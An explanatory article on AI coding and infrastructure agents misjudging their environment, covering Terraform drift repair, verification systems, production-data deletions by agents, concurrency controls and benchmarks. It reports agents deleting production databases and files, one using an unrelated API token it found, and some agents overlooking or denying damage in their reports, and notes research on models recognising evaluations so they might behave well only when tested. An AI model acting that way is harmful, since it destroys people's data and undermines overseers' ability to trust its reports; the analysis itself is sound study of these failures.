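Reverting a tag does little harm, but suppose an engineer uses the AWS website to move `weather-db` to a more powerful machine during an outage. Later, an agent adds a fifth server to the configuration and runs a plan, which ends with "1 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy". The change would move the database back to the weaker machine. An agent that checks only for its new server would approve the plan and could bring back the outage.

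If an engineer changes a resource that Terraform manages by hand during an outage, the next Terraform plan lists a step that would undo the change. The plan doesn't include a new server that the engineer created by hand, because Terraform doesn't manage it.

Terraform has a refresh-only mode, which updates the state file to match outside changes without touching the resources. Someone also has to edit the configuration, which still has the old settings, or the next ordinary plan will propose restoring them.

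### Repairing drift from the cloud's logs

Yang and colleagues built NSync, a system in which an agent makes these edits. It works from an audit log AWS keeps of requests to its services. Terraform, the AWS website and the command line all make changes by sending such requests, so the log includes changes that Terraform has no record of.

NSync first discards requests that only read information, along with failed retries. The test logs averaged 183 to 3,736 events, depending on the project, but only about 8 to 10 of these changed anything. A language model labels each remaining request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching a resource. Fixed rules then shorten the list, for example by removing both requests when a resource was attached and later detached.

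An agent uses this list to edit the configuration. It checks its work with the `drift_report` tool, which returns a short version of a plan that lists only the resources that still differ and where the configuration defines them. Another tool has the agent review all its edits so far. The agent can also save notes on what worked, for use in later repairs to the same project. None of these steps changes the live infrastructure.

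To test NSync, Yang and colleagues deployed five public Terraform projects with between 47 and 1,930 resources. They then created 372 scenarios by altering the resources from a separate folder, so the original state file had no record of the changes. A repair was correct if a plan made with the true state proposed nothing except importing the new resources. The baseline agent used the same model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), the same logs, and ordinary tools for editing files and running commands.

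| System | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in three attempts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 49% | 71% | 0.69 million |
| NSync without saved notes | 76% | 95% | 0.40 million |
| NSync | 80% | 97% | 0.47 million |

The abstract reports the results for three attempts, but success on one attempt is probably the better guide to everyday use, because an engineer with three different patches has no reference solution to show which one is right. With one attempt, one repair in five was still wrong.

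The most useful part of NSync was the shorter plan from `drift_report`. On one of the five projects, the full system got 98% of scenarios right within three attempts, compared with 60% without `drift_report` and 57% for the baseline. Skipping the steps that label and shorten the log didn't change accuracy on that project, but it raised token use from 0.51 to 0.66 million.

The baseline agent read ordinary plans before acting, but these were long and full of irrelevant detail, and they present drift as something to undo. This sometimes led the agent to conclude that it should apply the old configuration, which would have reverted the changes it was supposed to record.

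NSync keeps every outside change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave telling good changes from bad ones to future work. If an agent had created four duplicate servers for the weather service, NSync would presumably write all four into the configuration, and an engineer would still have to notice that nobody wanted them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model, and a newer one might cope better with ordinary plans, which would narrow the gap.

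### Checking each finding twice

NSync depends on the log being right. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when an agent's tools return wrong information without an error message. A tool that returns an empty list may have found nothing or may be broken. The missing state file had much the same effect on Grigorev's agent, since Terraform worked normally and reported that everything needed creating.

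In RIVA, one agent chooses something to verify, such as whether a server is reachable, and interprets the evidence, while a second agent writes and runs the commands. They share a record of past checks, and the first agent can't reach a conclusion until K different tools have tested the same thing. With K = 2, an agent in Grigorev's situation would have had to compare Terraform's output with another source, such as a list of resources from AWS, and the two would not have matched.

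The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark that runs small cloud applications and introduces faults, which the agent has to detect, locate or explain. In some runs, they altered the tool that reads logs or the one that reads performance metrics so that it returned empty text. The baseline was a single agent, and both systems used the open model gpt-oss-120b. Average success rates were as follows:

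| System | All tools working | Log tool returns nothing | Metrics tool returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Abuzakuk and colleagues' results with working tools, RIVA does better than the single agent only when it has to check everything a second way. With K = 1, it has the same two agents but does no better. This suggests that the division of labor between the two agents does not explain most of the improvement, although Abuzakuk and colleagues say it does.

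Requiring a third check reduced success to zero. AIOpsLab doesn't offer three different ways to test the same thing, so the system kept looking for a third until it ran out of steps. The failure came from the rule's rigidity, and the researchers suggest letting the system continue with lower confidence instead. But any rule that requires an agent to look before acting could fail the same way if the agent cannot satisfy it.

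The evidence about broken tools is weaker than the headline comparison of 50.0% to 27.3% suggests. Breaking a tool barely affected the single agent's average, and RIVA did better with a broken tool than with all its tools working. This may be partly because logs are long and distracting. On the detection tasks, the single agent's success rate rose from 50.0% to 62.5% when the log tool returned nothing, apparently because the agent turned to the clearer metrics. The experiment supports checking twice but doesn't show much about whether this protects an agent from false information.

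AIOpsLab also tests agents on faults in running applications. Its tasks don't include comparing a Terraform configuration with real resources, so RIVA's results are only indirect evidence that RIVA can find drift. Abuzakuk and colleagues call the benchmark too restrictive and ask for one closer to real deployments. The NSync scenarios are closer, because they begin with an account full of resources, some of which the state file doesn't list. But the agent's only task is to edit the configuration, so the results don't show how often it would duplicate a resource or delete the original. Measuring that would require giving agents a populated test account and an empty state file, asking for one small addition, and counting what they create and delete.

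## Mistaking one environment for another

The agent that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform ran a working command with the wrong state file. Agents make the same kind of mistake with databases, disks and folders. They have inspected the system and know what they want to change, but they are wrong about which environment they are in or what a command will affect.

Alongside production, most companies run a second copy of a service, called staging, where engineers try out changes. The weather service might have a database in each, both named `weather` and with the same tables. A program connects to a database using a connection string, which contains the database's address, a user name and a password. If the addresses are `db-7f3a` and `db-91c2`, an agent can't tell from the strings which database holds the real customers. An agent that finds `db-7f3a` in a file named `test-settings` will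 probably assume it is the staging database, and will be wrong if somebody once pasted the production address there. The agent could usually find out which database it is by looking up the newest customer request in it.

### Endsley's three levels

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, published the standard account of such mistakes in 1995, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. Situation awareness, in her theory, has three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot might read the altimeter, understand that the plane is below its planned path, and project that it will reach a ridge in forty seconds. Each level depends on the ones before it. An agent that has to reset the staging database could fail at any of them:

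| Level | How the agent could fail |
|---|---|
| Perceiving | It never sees which address its command will use |
| Understanding | It sees `db-7f3a` and takes it for staging |
| Projecting | It knows that `db-7f3a` is production but does not foresee that the command will empty it |

In 1996, Jones and Endsley sorted errors from aviation incident reports this way and put about three-quarters of them at the first level. Three agent incidents from 2026 seem to have gone wrong at different levels, though three is far too few to estimate proportions. An agent's trajectory records everything it perceived, which is more than investigators usually have for a pilot. It is harder to establish how the agent interpreted that information, and the public accounts of these incidents don't include full trajectories.

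### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. The founder described the incident the next day in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It looked for an API token (a password for programs), found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume with a certain ID. That volume held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too.

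When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it had not checked whether other environments used the same volume ID or read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. The agent had the ID but misunderstood what it referred to. Looking up which services used the volume should have revealed the mistake.

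The agent's account deserves some caution. When a model has to explain an earlier action, it produces a plausible explanation from the text in its context, which may not match what led to the action. Someone with the trajectory could confirm that the agent never looked up the volume, but would find it harder to confirm that it guessed.

It also isn't clear how an agent working in staging came to use a production volume's ID. Either the two environments shared one volume and the agent wrongly assumed that only staging used it, or they had separate volumes and the agent picked the wrong one.

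*Postgress volume lost* (2026) is a thread on Railway's forum about another customer's volume, which was deleted on April 13. In it, a Railway employee points out that the API documentation warns that such deletions are permanent. Railway's 48-hour recovery period applied only to volumes deleted through its website. An agent that read the documentation would have known that it could not undo the deletion, but not whose data was on the volume.

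Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), disagrees with Crane about whether customers could create tokens with narrower access, but not about what this token could do. It also suggests that agents, unlike people, often don't know that production and staging mean different things. That doesn't fit this case very well, because the agent apparently knew the difference and thought it was working in staging. A tired engineer with an unlabeled ID could make the same mistake.

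PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the rest of the data, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both companies confirmed the recovery.

### A comparison that emptied the database

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, directly to the production database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and the website lost all 22 of its tables.

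Prisma is a tool that manages a database's structure through migrations, which are files of changes applied in order. Its `diff` command compares two versions of the structure. To work out the structure the migrations produce, Prisma may need to replay them in a spare database, called the shadow database. Writing for Prisma, Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma usually creates this database itself, but with some hosting companies the user has to supply one, and the agent supplied the production database.

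Prisma emptied the database and began rebuilding the tables from an outdated folder of migrations. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma didn't recreate even empty tables for blog posts and API keys, because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

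A command that compares two structures looks like a way to check what exists. A rule requiring the agent to inspect the database before changing it might therefore have encouraged the agent to run this command. A command's name isn't enough to establish that it only reads, because that can depend on what it does with its arguments.

Antipov says the agent mistook production for a temporary environment, which would be a failure of understanding. But the public accounts document the command, not what the agent believed when it ran it. The agent might have known that the address belonged to production but not that Prisma would wipe the database, which would be a failure of projection. This seems somewhat more likely, since the developer had connected the agent to production to make repairs, but it's a guess.

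Either way, the agent could have checked. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the main and shadow databases. Counting the users would also have shown that this database wasn't disposable, since a disposable one should contain nothing of value. None of the accounts of the incident mentions the agent checking before it ran the command. A few minutes later, the agent stopped to assess the damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

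Madden blames such losses on tools, not agents. Prisma had an interest in that argument because it was promoting a new version without a shadow database. But the shadow database design does make the mistake easy, since entering an address in the wrong field can delete data when the user only meant to run a comparison.

### Folders that led somewhere else

The evidence for the third incident is thinner. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared. Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. However, the developer did give a specific explanation of the cause.

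The agent had to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. It found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. If `mirror\data` is a junction to `project\data`, `mirror\data\prices.csv` looks like a file in the mirror, but deleting it removes the file from the live project. The script followed the junctions and deleted what it found there.

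The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, and the developer attributed only 7,332 of them to the mirror. The script also damaged the project's Git history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated the junctions as actual folders. The agent seems not to have noticed that they were junctions, though it could have found out with one command, because an ordinary Windows folder listing labels them. It is unclear from the accounts whether the agent ever ran one. If it did, the label was in its history and the agent failed to understand what it meant.

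Counting the files before deleting them might not have raised suspicion, because a full copy of a large project should contain tens of thousands. A list of the files would also have looked safe, because every path began with `mirror`. The script needed to check the real location of each path and leave anything outside the mirror untouched.

### Situational awareness in AI research

AI researchers usually use "situational awareness" more narrowly, to mean a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. They study it partly because a model that can recognize a safety test could behave well only during the test.

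The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some ask for facts about the model, such as what kind of system it is or whether it can affect the outside world. Others ask it to predict its own behavior, recognize text it wrote, or judge whether a passage comes from its training data, a test or a conversation with a real user. In some tasks the model must act on such knowledge, for example by following an instruction that applies only to the model with its name. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

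Later work has focused on whether models recognize tests. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. The score was the probability of rating a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Researchers at Google DeepMind (Phuong and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on eleven tasks that require reasoning about themselves and their deployment, and found no concerning level of ability in the models of that time.

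These studies say little about the incidents above, because "test" has two meanings. A test of the model is different from a test copy of a company's database:

| | Production database | Staging database |
|---|---|---|
| Real use of the model | PocketOS's customer records | The staging copy the agent thought it was changing |
| Evaluation of the model | A simulated live database | A simulated staging database |

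Needham and colleagues measured whether models can tell the rows apart, so a perfect score on the dataset would not have helped the PocketOS agent, which needed to tell the columns apart.

A model can learn during training that it is a language model and which company made it, and this stays true wherever it runs. But which database a connection string opens depends on one company's settings, which an engineer can change at any time. The model's weights can't contain that information, so the agent has to look it up or be told. It would help if the agent recognized that it lacks this information.

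### Tests of production and staging

Two studies from 2026 examine something closer to this problem. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 routine operations such as restarting a server or deleting an old web route. Each operation has 32 versions of its instruction, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether the action affects a contained area or a shared or production one. The simulated environment and the right action stay the same, so only the wording varies. A program compares the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent changed the wrong thing or more than it needed to.

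The researchers tested five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, it did one or both, though the abstract gives this range for all runs. Agents changed the wrong object mainly because the target was vague, such as "the old one" when several things fit. They were only slightly less likely to act when the wording placed the action in production.

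The overall figure is a poor guide to ordinary work, because the benchmark makes most of its instructions vague on purpose. The finding about production is more interesting, but agents aren't always wrong to act without hesitating. An engineer who asks for a restart of one named production server wants the agent to do it. The worrying cases are those where the target is vague and the stakes are high. Because only the instruction changes, the benchmark tests whether agents respond to the word "production" but doesn't test whether they can discover that they are in a production environment. The PocketOS agent needed to discover this for itself, since its instructions were about staging.

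*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested agents on a simulated shop with production and staging data side by side in nine database systems. The agents received tasks such as "Staging looks corrupted. Reset it completely." The clearest confusion occurred in Valkey, which numbers its databases instead of naming them. Every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data. `FLUSHDB` empties whichever database the agent is in. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials that lost data, an agent ran it to clear staging and emptied production, presumably because it had not switched databases first. Another 15 losses came from `FLUSHALL`, which empties every database on the server. In Endsley's terms, the agents in the 23 trials misunderstood which database they were in, while those that ran `FLUSHALL` probably misjudged how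 far the command reached.

Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that their layout contributed to the result. If staging had been in database 0, an agent that forgot to switch would have cleared the right data by luck, and nobody would have noticed the mistake. The agents also used small open models, which completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks in Valkey and two of the other systems. A stronger model might rarely forget to switch, so the 23 trials are better evidence of how the confusion arises than of how often current agents make this mistake.

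*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) covers a wider range of mistakes. It found that agents failed to read something they depended on, or misread it, in up to 98.5% of cases in system tasks, compared with 21.67% to 33.33% when writing code. These figures combine agents that never looked with agents that looked and misunderstood, so they don't show how common misreading is.

A direct test would give an agent the same instruction in two environments, for example to reset the test database named in a settings file. In one environment the address would open a test database, and in the other it would open production. The agent could discover the difference only by checking. Its ability to tell them apart would be

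D = Pr(resets | test) − Pr(resets | production)

An agent that always resets the database scores 0, as does an agent that never resets it. Only an agent that checks and draws the right conclusion can score close to 1.

### Why nobody knows how often this happens

Incident reports can't show how often agents confuse two environments. Calculating that rate would require dividing the number of times it happened by the number of times agents worked where it could have happened, and companies don't publish either number.

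The existing reports are a skewed sample. A deletion becomes public when it is dramatic and the victim chooses to write about it. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to 6abc. One incident can also produce several reports. The AI Incident Database lists three for the July deletion, including the developer's own Reddit post.

Harmless mistakes mostly go unrecorded. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team where two agents deleted tables from production systems while debugging. Both were temporary tables that the developer had just made and planned to rebuild, so the company did not count either deletion as an incident. The agents may have known the tables were temporary, or they may have been lucky, and a log of the command and its outcome isn't enough to tell which.

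Victims may not always find out about the damage, either. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, agents left no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials where they caused some, usually because they ran out of turns. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents overlooked or denied the change. The researchers knew about the damage because they compared the data before and after, but a company with a missing table may have no way to do that.

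Benchmarks can't show how often agents mistake one environment for another in production, because benchmark designers choose how often a trap appears. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise says that results from controlled tests don't establish a rate of incidents in production. It adds that sparse evidence about frequency doesn't determine how urgently a company should deal with an agent that can reach its live data. A company can check whether its own agents have that access without knowing how often other companies' agents have misused it.

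## When the environment changes after the survey

An agent can survey the right environment carefully and still act on false information, because the environment may change before the agent acts. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes how it affects agents when something modifies a file or a service's reply after the agent checks it but before the agent uses what it learned.

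Agents often act long after they check. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides an agent's operation into a read, a period in which the model generates its response, and a write. A typical database transaction takes milliseconds, but generating the response can take minutes. During that time, a colleague, another agent or a code formatter can change a file the agent has read, while the agent's history keeps the old text. If the agent read at nine o'clock that a customer's limit was 100, its prompt still contains that number at eleven, even if the limit has since changed.

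Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark of 66 tasks for this problem and tried three countermeasures. One combines the check and the action into a single tool call, so the model generates nothing between them. Together, the three countermeasures reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%.

### Two agents and one file

Suppose two agents are working on the weather service's `throttle.py`. Agent A has to raise a large client's limit to 500, and agent B has to exempt the monthly billing job. Each agent overwrites the whole file when it saves.

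| Time | Action | Contents of `throttle.py` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A reads version 1 | Limit of 100, no exemption |
| 9:01 | B reads version 1 | Limit of 100, no exemption |
| 9:03 | A writes version 2 | Limit of 500, no exemption |
| 9:05 | B adds the exemption to its copy of version 1 and writes version 3 | Limit of 100, exemption |

B has erased A's work. Neither agent gets an error message, and both report success. Programmers call this a lost update. Khan reproduced a real one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, by running the project's own test for it.

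A tool that replaces only a chosen passage would have kept A's change, because B's edit is elsewhere in the file. But B would still have an outdated idea of the rest of the file, which matters if its new code depends on the limit.

### Locks

A lock gives one agent the sole right to use a file until that agent releases the lock. If A locks `throttle.py` before reading it, B has to wait until 9:03, then reads version 2 and adds the exemption to that, so both changes survive. The lock has to cover the read as well as the write. If B reads at 9:01 and asks for the lock only when it is ready to write, it will wait its turn and still erase A's work.

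Waiting causes long delays when each agent takes minutes. Locks can also cause a deadlock, in which two agents each hold a file that the other needs and neither can continue. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on ten pairs of tasks, chosen so that the two agents would interfere with each other. Some tasks ran in a simulated office and others on a live cloud cluster. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended in a state that the agents could have reached by taking turns. Locks prevented most of the errors, but they caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the agents finished only 4% sooner than if they had taken turns.

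Coding agents more often use a weaker kind of lock, in which an agent announces that it is working on a file but nothing physically stops another agent from writing to it. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, gave agents a tool for claiming files, which refuses a claim if another agent already holds the file. They estimate how often agents would collide without it. If N agents each pick one of K files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is

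p = 1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If each agent picks one of five files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% with two agents and 81% with four. The real rate is probably higher, since agents with the same task tend to pick the same files.

Cho and Lee had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents write a financial ledger service of at least 15 files, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1:

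| Setup | Mean score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents in separate folders, combined by keeping the later version of each file | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents in a shared folder | 0.575 | 11 |
| The same, with instructions to cooperate | 0.588 | 7 |
| The same, with tools for claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 |

In the first setup, one agent's `server.ts` silently replaced the other's, and two agents did worse than one. This result exaggerates the danger of working separately, because each agent had attempted the whole task and the merged code mixed files from two different programs. The evidence that claiming work helps is also weaker than the difference between the top and bottom rows suggests, because adding the claim and message tools raised the mean by 0.081, which is within the margin of error.

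Claims keep two agents from writing to the same file, but the agents can still write files that don't work together. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, studied a main agent that can hand parts of a program to subagents working in the same folder. On randomly selected tasks, programs built with subagents passed roughly 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than programs built by one agent, but cost up to 3.8 times more to produce. The code built with subagents had more files and shorter functions, but dividing it up could break the program where the parts depended on each other.

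### Comparing versions at the moment of writing

A system can also let agents work without waiting and check for changes when one of them writes. Each file has a version number, and an agent that writes to a file has to give the version number it last read. In the example, B would submit its edit at 9:05 with the number 1, and the system would reject it because the file is now at version 2.

This simple check covers only the file that the agent is writing. If B had read the customers' limits in a settings file and A had changed that file instead, B's write to `throttle.py` would go through. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, closed this gap in a system called STORM. It keeps a set S of every file g that the agent has read, with the version v that it saw, and accepts a write only if

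v = current version of g, for every (g, v) in S

When STORM rejects a write, it sends the agent the current file and a list of any other files that have changed. If the target file changed, STORM also sends the differences. It then briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark in which agents fill in the missing code of 16 Python libraries. The average share of tests passed per library was:

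| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% | 75.3% | 65.2% |
| Four agents with separate copies, merged later | 63.8% | 57.4% | 44.0% |
| Four agents with STORM | 82.5% | 70.5% | 63.2% |

STORM did better than separate copies with every model, but better than a single agent only with Sonnet. It still passed more tests in total than the single agent with all three models, because it did well on large libraries with many tests. With Sonnet it cost about four times as much. In a further test, Sonnet agents shared a folder with only an instruction to stay out of each other's files, and passed 65.4%. Liu, Chen and colleagues write that agents often broke this rule and silently overwrote each other's work, though they don't count how often.

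STORM's check compares file versions, so it misses files that didn't exist when the agent looked. If a colleague adds a rate limiter in a new file after the agent has searched for one, none of the files the agent read have changed, so the agent's duplicate limiter passes the check.

The other blind spot is a change that comes just after the write. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues recorded a case on a live cluster where a faulty update had left three services running a bad version. One agent listed the services to repair. A second agent had to make a trial copy of one of them, geo, using whatever version geo was running. It read geo's version at 4.5 seconds and created the copy at 6.1. At 8.2 seconds, the first agent repaired the three services on its list, which it had made before the copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the bad version. What the second agent had read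 was still current when it wrote, so comparing versions at that moment would have found nothing wrong.

To catch this, a system has to keep checking for changes after the write. When an agent finishes its task, the system can recheck everything the agent read and make it start over if anything has changed. On the ten pairs of tasks, this was 7% slower than having the agents take turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues' system, CoAgent, instead notifies the agent of the change and lets it decide what to redo. After being notified, the second agent corrected its trial copy with one command. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns, used 15% more tokens, and got about 95% of trials right. In the remaining 5%, the agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

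### Separate copies that merge cleanly

Many teams give each agent its own copy of the repository and merge the copies at the end. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls this the safest default when several sessions make changes at once. Nobody can overwrite an agent's files while it works, but the agent can't see what the others are doing.

Git merges two copies by comparing each with the version they started from. If the changes touch different lines, it keeps both, and if they touch the same lines, it reports a conflict for someone to resolve.

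Two edits that merge cleanly but contradict each other are more dangerous than a reported conflict, which is at least visible. *MergirafSemi* (2026) calls this a false negative. Suppose `load_count` in the weather service returns the number of requests a customer has made this minute. Agent A changes it to return the number remaining and updates all the code that calls it. In another copy of the code, agent B adds a page that calculates the remaining requests as 100 minus `load_count`. The edits are in different files, so they merge without a conflict. A customer who has made 60 requests now sees that 60 remain, when the right answer is 40.

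Some merge tools compare the structure of the code instead of its lines, but they too look for incompatible changes to the same element, and here the changes are in different functions. A test of B's page run after the merge would catch the mistake, but the tests each agent ran in its own copy would miss it.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents avoid such contradictions, using 652 tasks in which two agents add different features to the same project. The agents work in separate copies of the project and can message each other. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent adding both features.

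Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent opened with a plan, compared with 51.5% of other runs. In one failed run, the agents had agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs closely and found that in 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not.

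These tasks are harder than ordinary teamwork because the benchmark's designers chose features that overlap. The two models are also no longer the newest. The agents could not check each other's code before the merge, so they had to rely on each other's descriptions of what had changed.

### Rejecting an edit to a changed file

Some coding harnesses compare versions even when only one agent is working. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, a blog post based on the tool's observed behavior, describes how Claude Code does this. When the agent reads a file, which it has to do before editing, the harness records the time. When the agent requests an edit, the harness rejects it if the file was modified after the recorded time.

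If the file has not changed since the agent read it, the harness may ask the user to approve the edit. Approval can take several minutes, so the harness checks the file again immediately before writing. Because antivirus and backup programs sometimes update a file's modification time without changing its contents, the harness also compares the text if the agent has read the whole file, and allows the edit if the text is the same.

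This check prevents the lost update in `throttle.py`, but it covers only the file that the agent is editing. The editing tool runs the check, so an agent that changes a file through a shell command bypasses it.

After a rejection, the agent should read the file again and reconsider its edit, but sometimes it sends the same edit again. In one command-line coding agent, developers counted 984 such rejections in a week, in 11 bursts averaging about 90 each. The longest burst had 295 rejections in five minutes. The error message included an instruction to read the file again, but the developers concluded that the agent kept retrying with the old contents. They suggested having the agent reread the file automatically and limiting the number of retries. STORM makes a separate reread unnecessary by including the file's new contents in the rejection.

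Rereading the file doesn't guarantee that the agent will reconsider its edit. It could ignore the changes and submit the same edit, which would then pass because the recorded time is recent.

### Changes that nobody announces

An agent whose edit is rejected at least learns that something has changed. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice a change without being told. In each of its 256 episodes, the agent plays a role, such as a factory supervisor, and chooses one of four actions for each case in a series. A case consists of eight numbers, and a hidden rule determines the best action from three of them.

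The cases come in 12 batches of eight. Before each batch, the agent can make up to 16 cases and see how well each action would do. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A new number replaces one of the three, and the effect of another reverses. Just before the change and again at the end, Wang and colleagues asked the agent which numbers mattered and in which direction.

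In 36.3% of the 2,037 episodes in which an agent gave both assessments, the two were identical. The models differed widely:

| Model | Same assessment before and after | Earlier test cases tried again after the change | Score for identifying what changed (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.1% | 10.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 21.9% | 7.0 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29.4% | 16.0 | 44.5 |
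| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.6% | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 44.3% | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.2% | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.6% | 0.7 | 10.0 |

An agent can change its assessment without understanding what changed. Llama 3.1 8B repeated its assessment in only a third of episodes, but it almost never identified what had changed, so most of its revisions were probably guesses. An agent can also repeat its assessment for more than one reason. Before the change, agents named exactly the right three numbers only 23.8% of the time, and an agent that never learned the old rule has little to revise. The 36.3% figure therefore includes both agents that held on to outdated knowledge and agents that knew little to begin with.

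The agents' choices also got worse. Among the six models that had done clearly better than guessing, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. By the last two batches, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. Agents that retried old test cases were more likely to identify the change. A different result for the same case is direct evidence that the rule has changed.

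The benchmark is a numerical puzzle, so its percentages may not carry over to coding. The agents had no warning that the rule might change, but when it did, their scores fell, which gave them a clue. A coding agent may get no such clue until a test fails or a customer complains.

Even agents that collected the right evidence sometimes missed the change. In one factory scheduling episode, rising output on a production line was at first a reason to intervene less, but after the change it was a reason to intervene more. GPT-6 Sol ran two tests that differed only in output, and the results indicated the new relationship. At the end, it correctly named the number that had become important after the change, but still said that rising output was a reason to intervene less.

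## How much looking is enough

An agent could avoid many of the mistakes described so far by looking longer, but every search takes time and money, and the environment can change while the agent is still reading. How long it should look depends mainly on what it could lose by acting too soon.

### The value of information

Decision theory has a standard way to calculate what looking is worth. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) illustrates it with a construction company deciding how much to pay a spy for the lowest rival bid on a contract. The company should pay at most its expected profit with the information minus its expected profit without it. If it would make the same bid whatever the spy reported, the information is worth nothing.

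The same reasoning gives a simple rule for an agent about to change something. Let p be the chance that the environment contains something relevant, such as an existing rate limiter, q the chance that a search finds it if it exists, L the loss from acting without knowing about it, and c the effort the search takes.

If the agent acts immediately, its expected loss is pL. If it searches first, it pays c, and it suffers the loss only if the thing exists and the search misses it, which makes c + p(1 − q)L. Searching is therefore better when

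pqL > c

When a search is free, any chance of a useful result justifies it. SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022) gives the general theorem that one should always wait for free evidence that might change the decision.

The rule assumes that the agent acts on what it finds. In FixedBench, the benchmark of bugs that had already been fixed, agents sometimes recognized the fix and edited the code anyway, so their checking was wasted. The rule also doesn't account for searches that mislead the agent, as when it finds a partial fix and wrongly leaves the bug alone.

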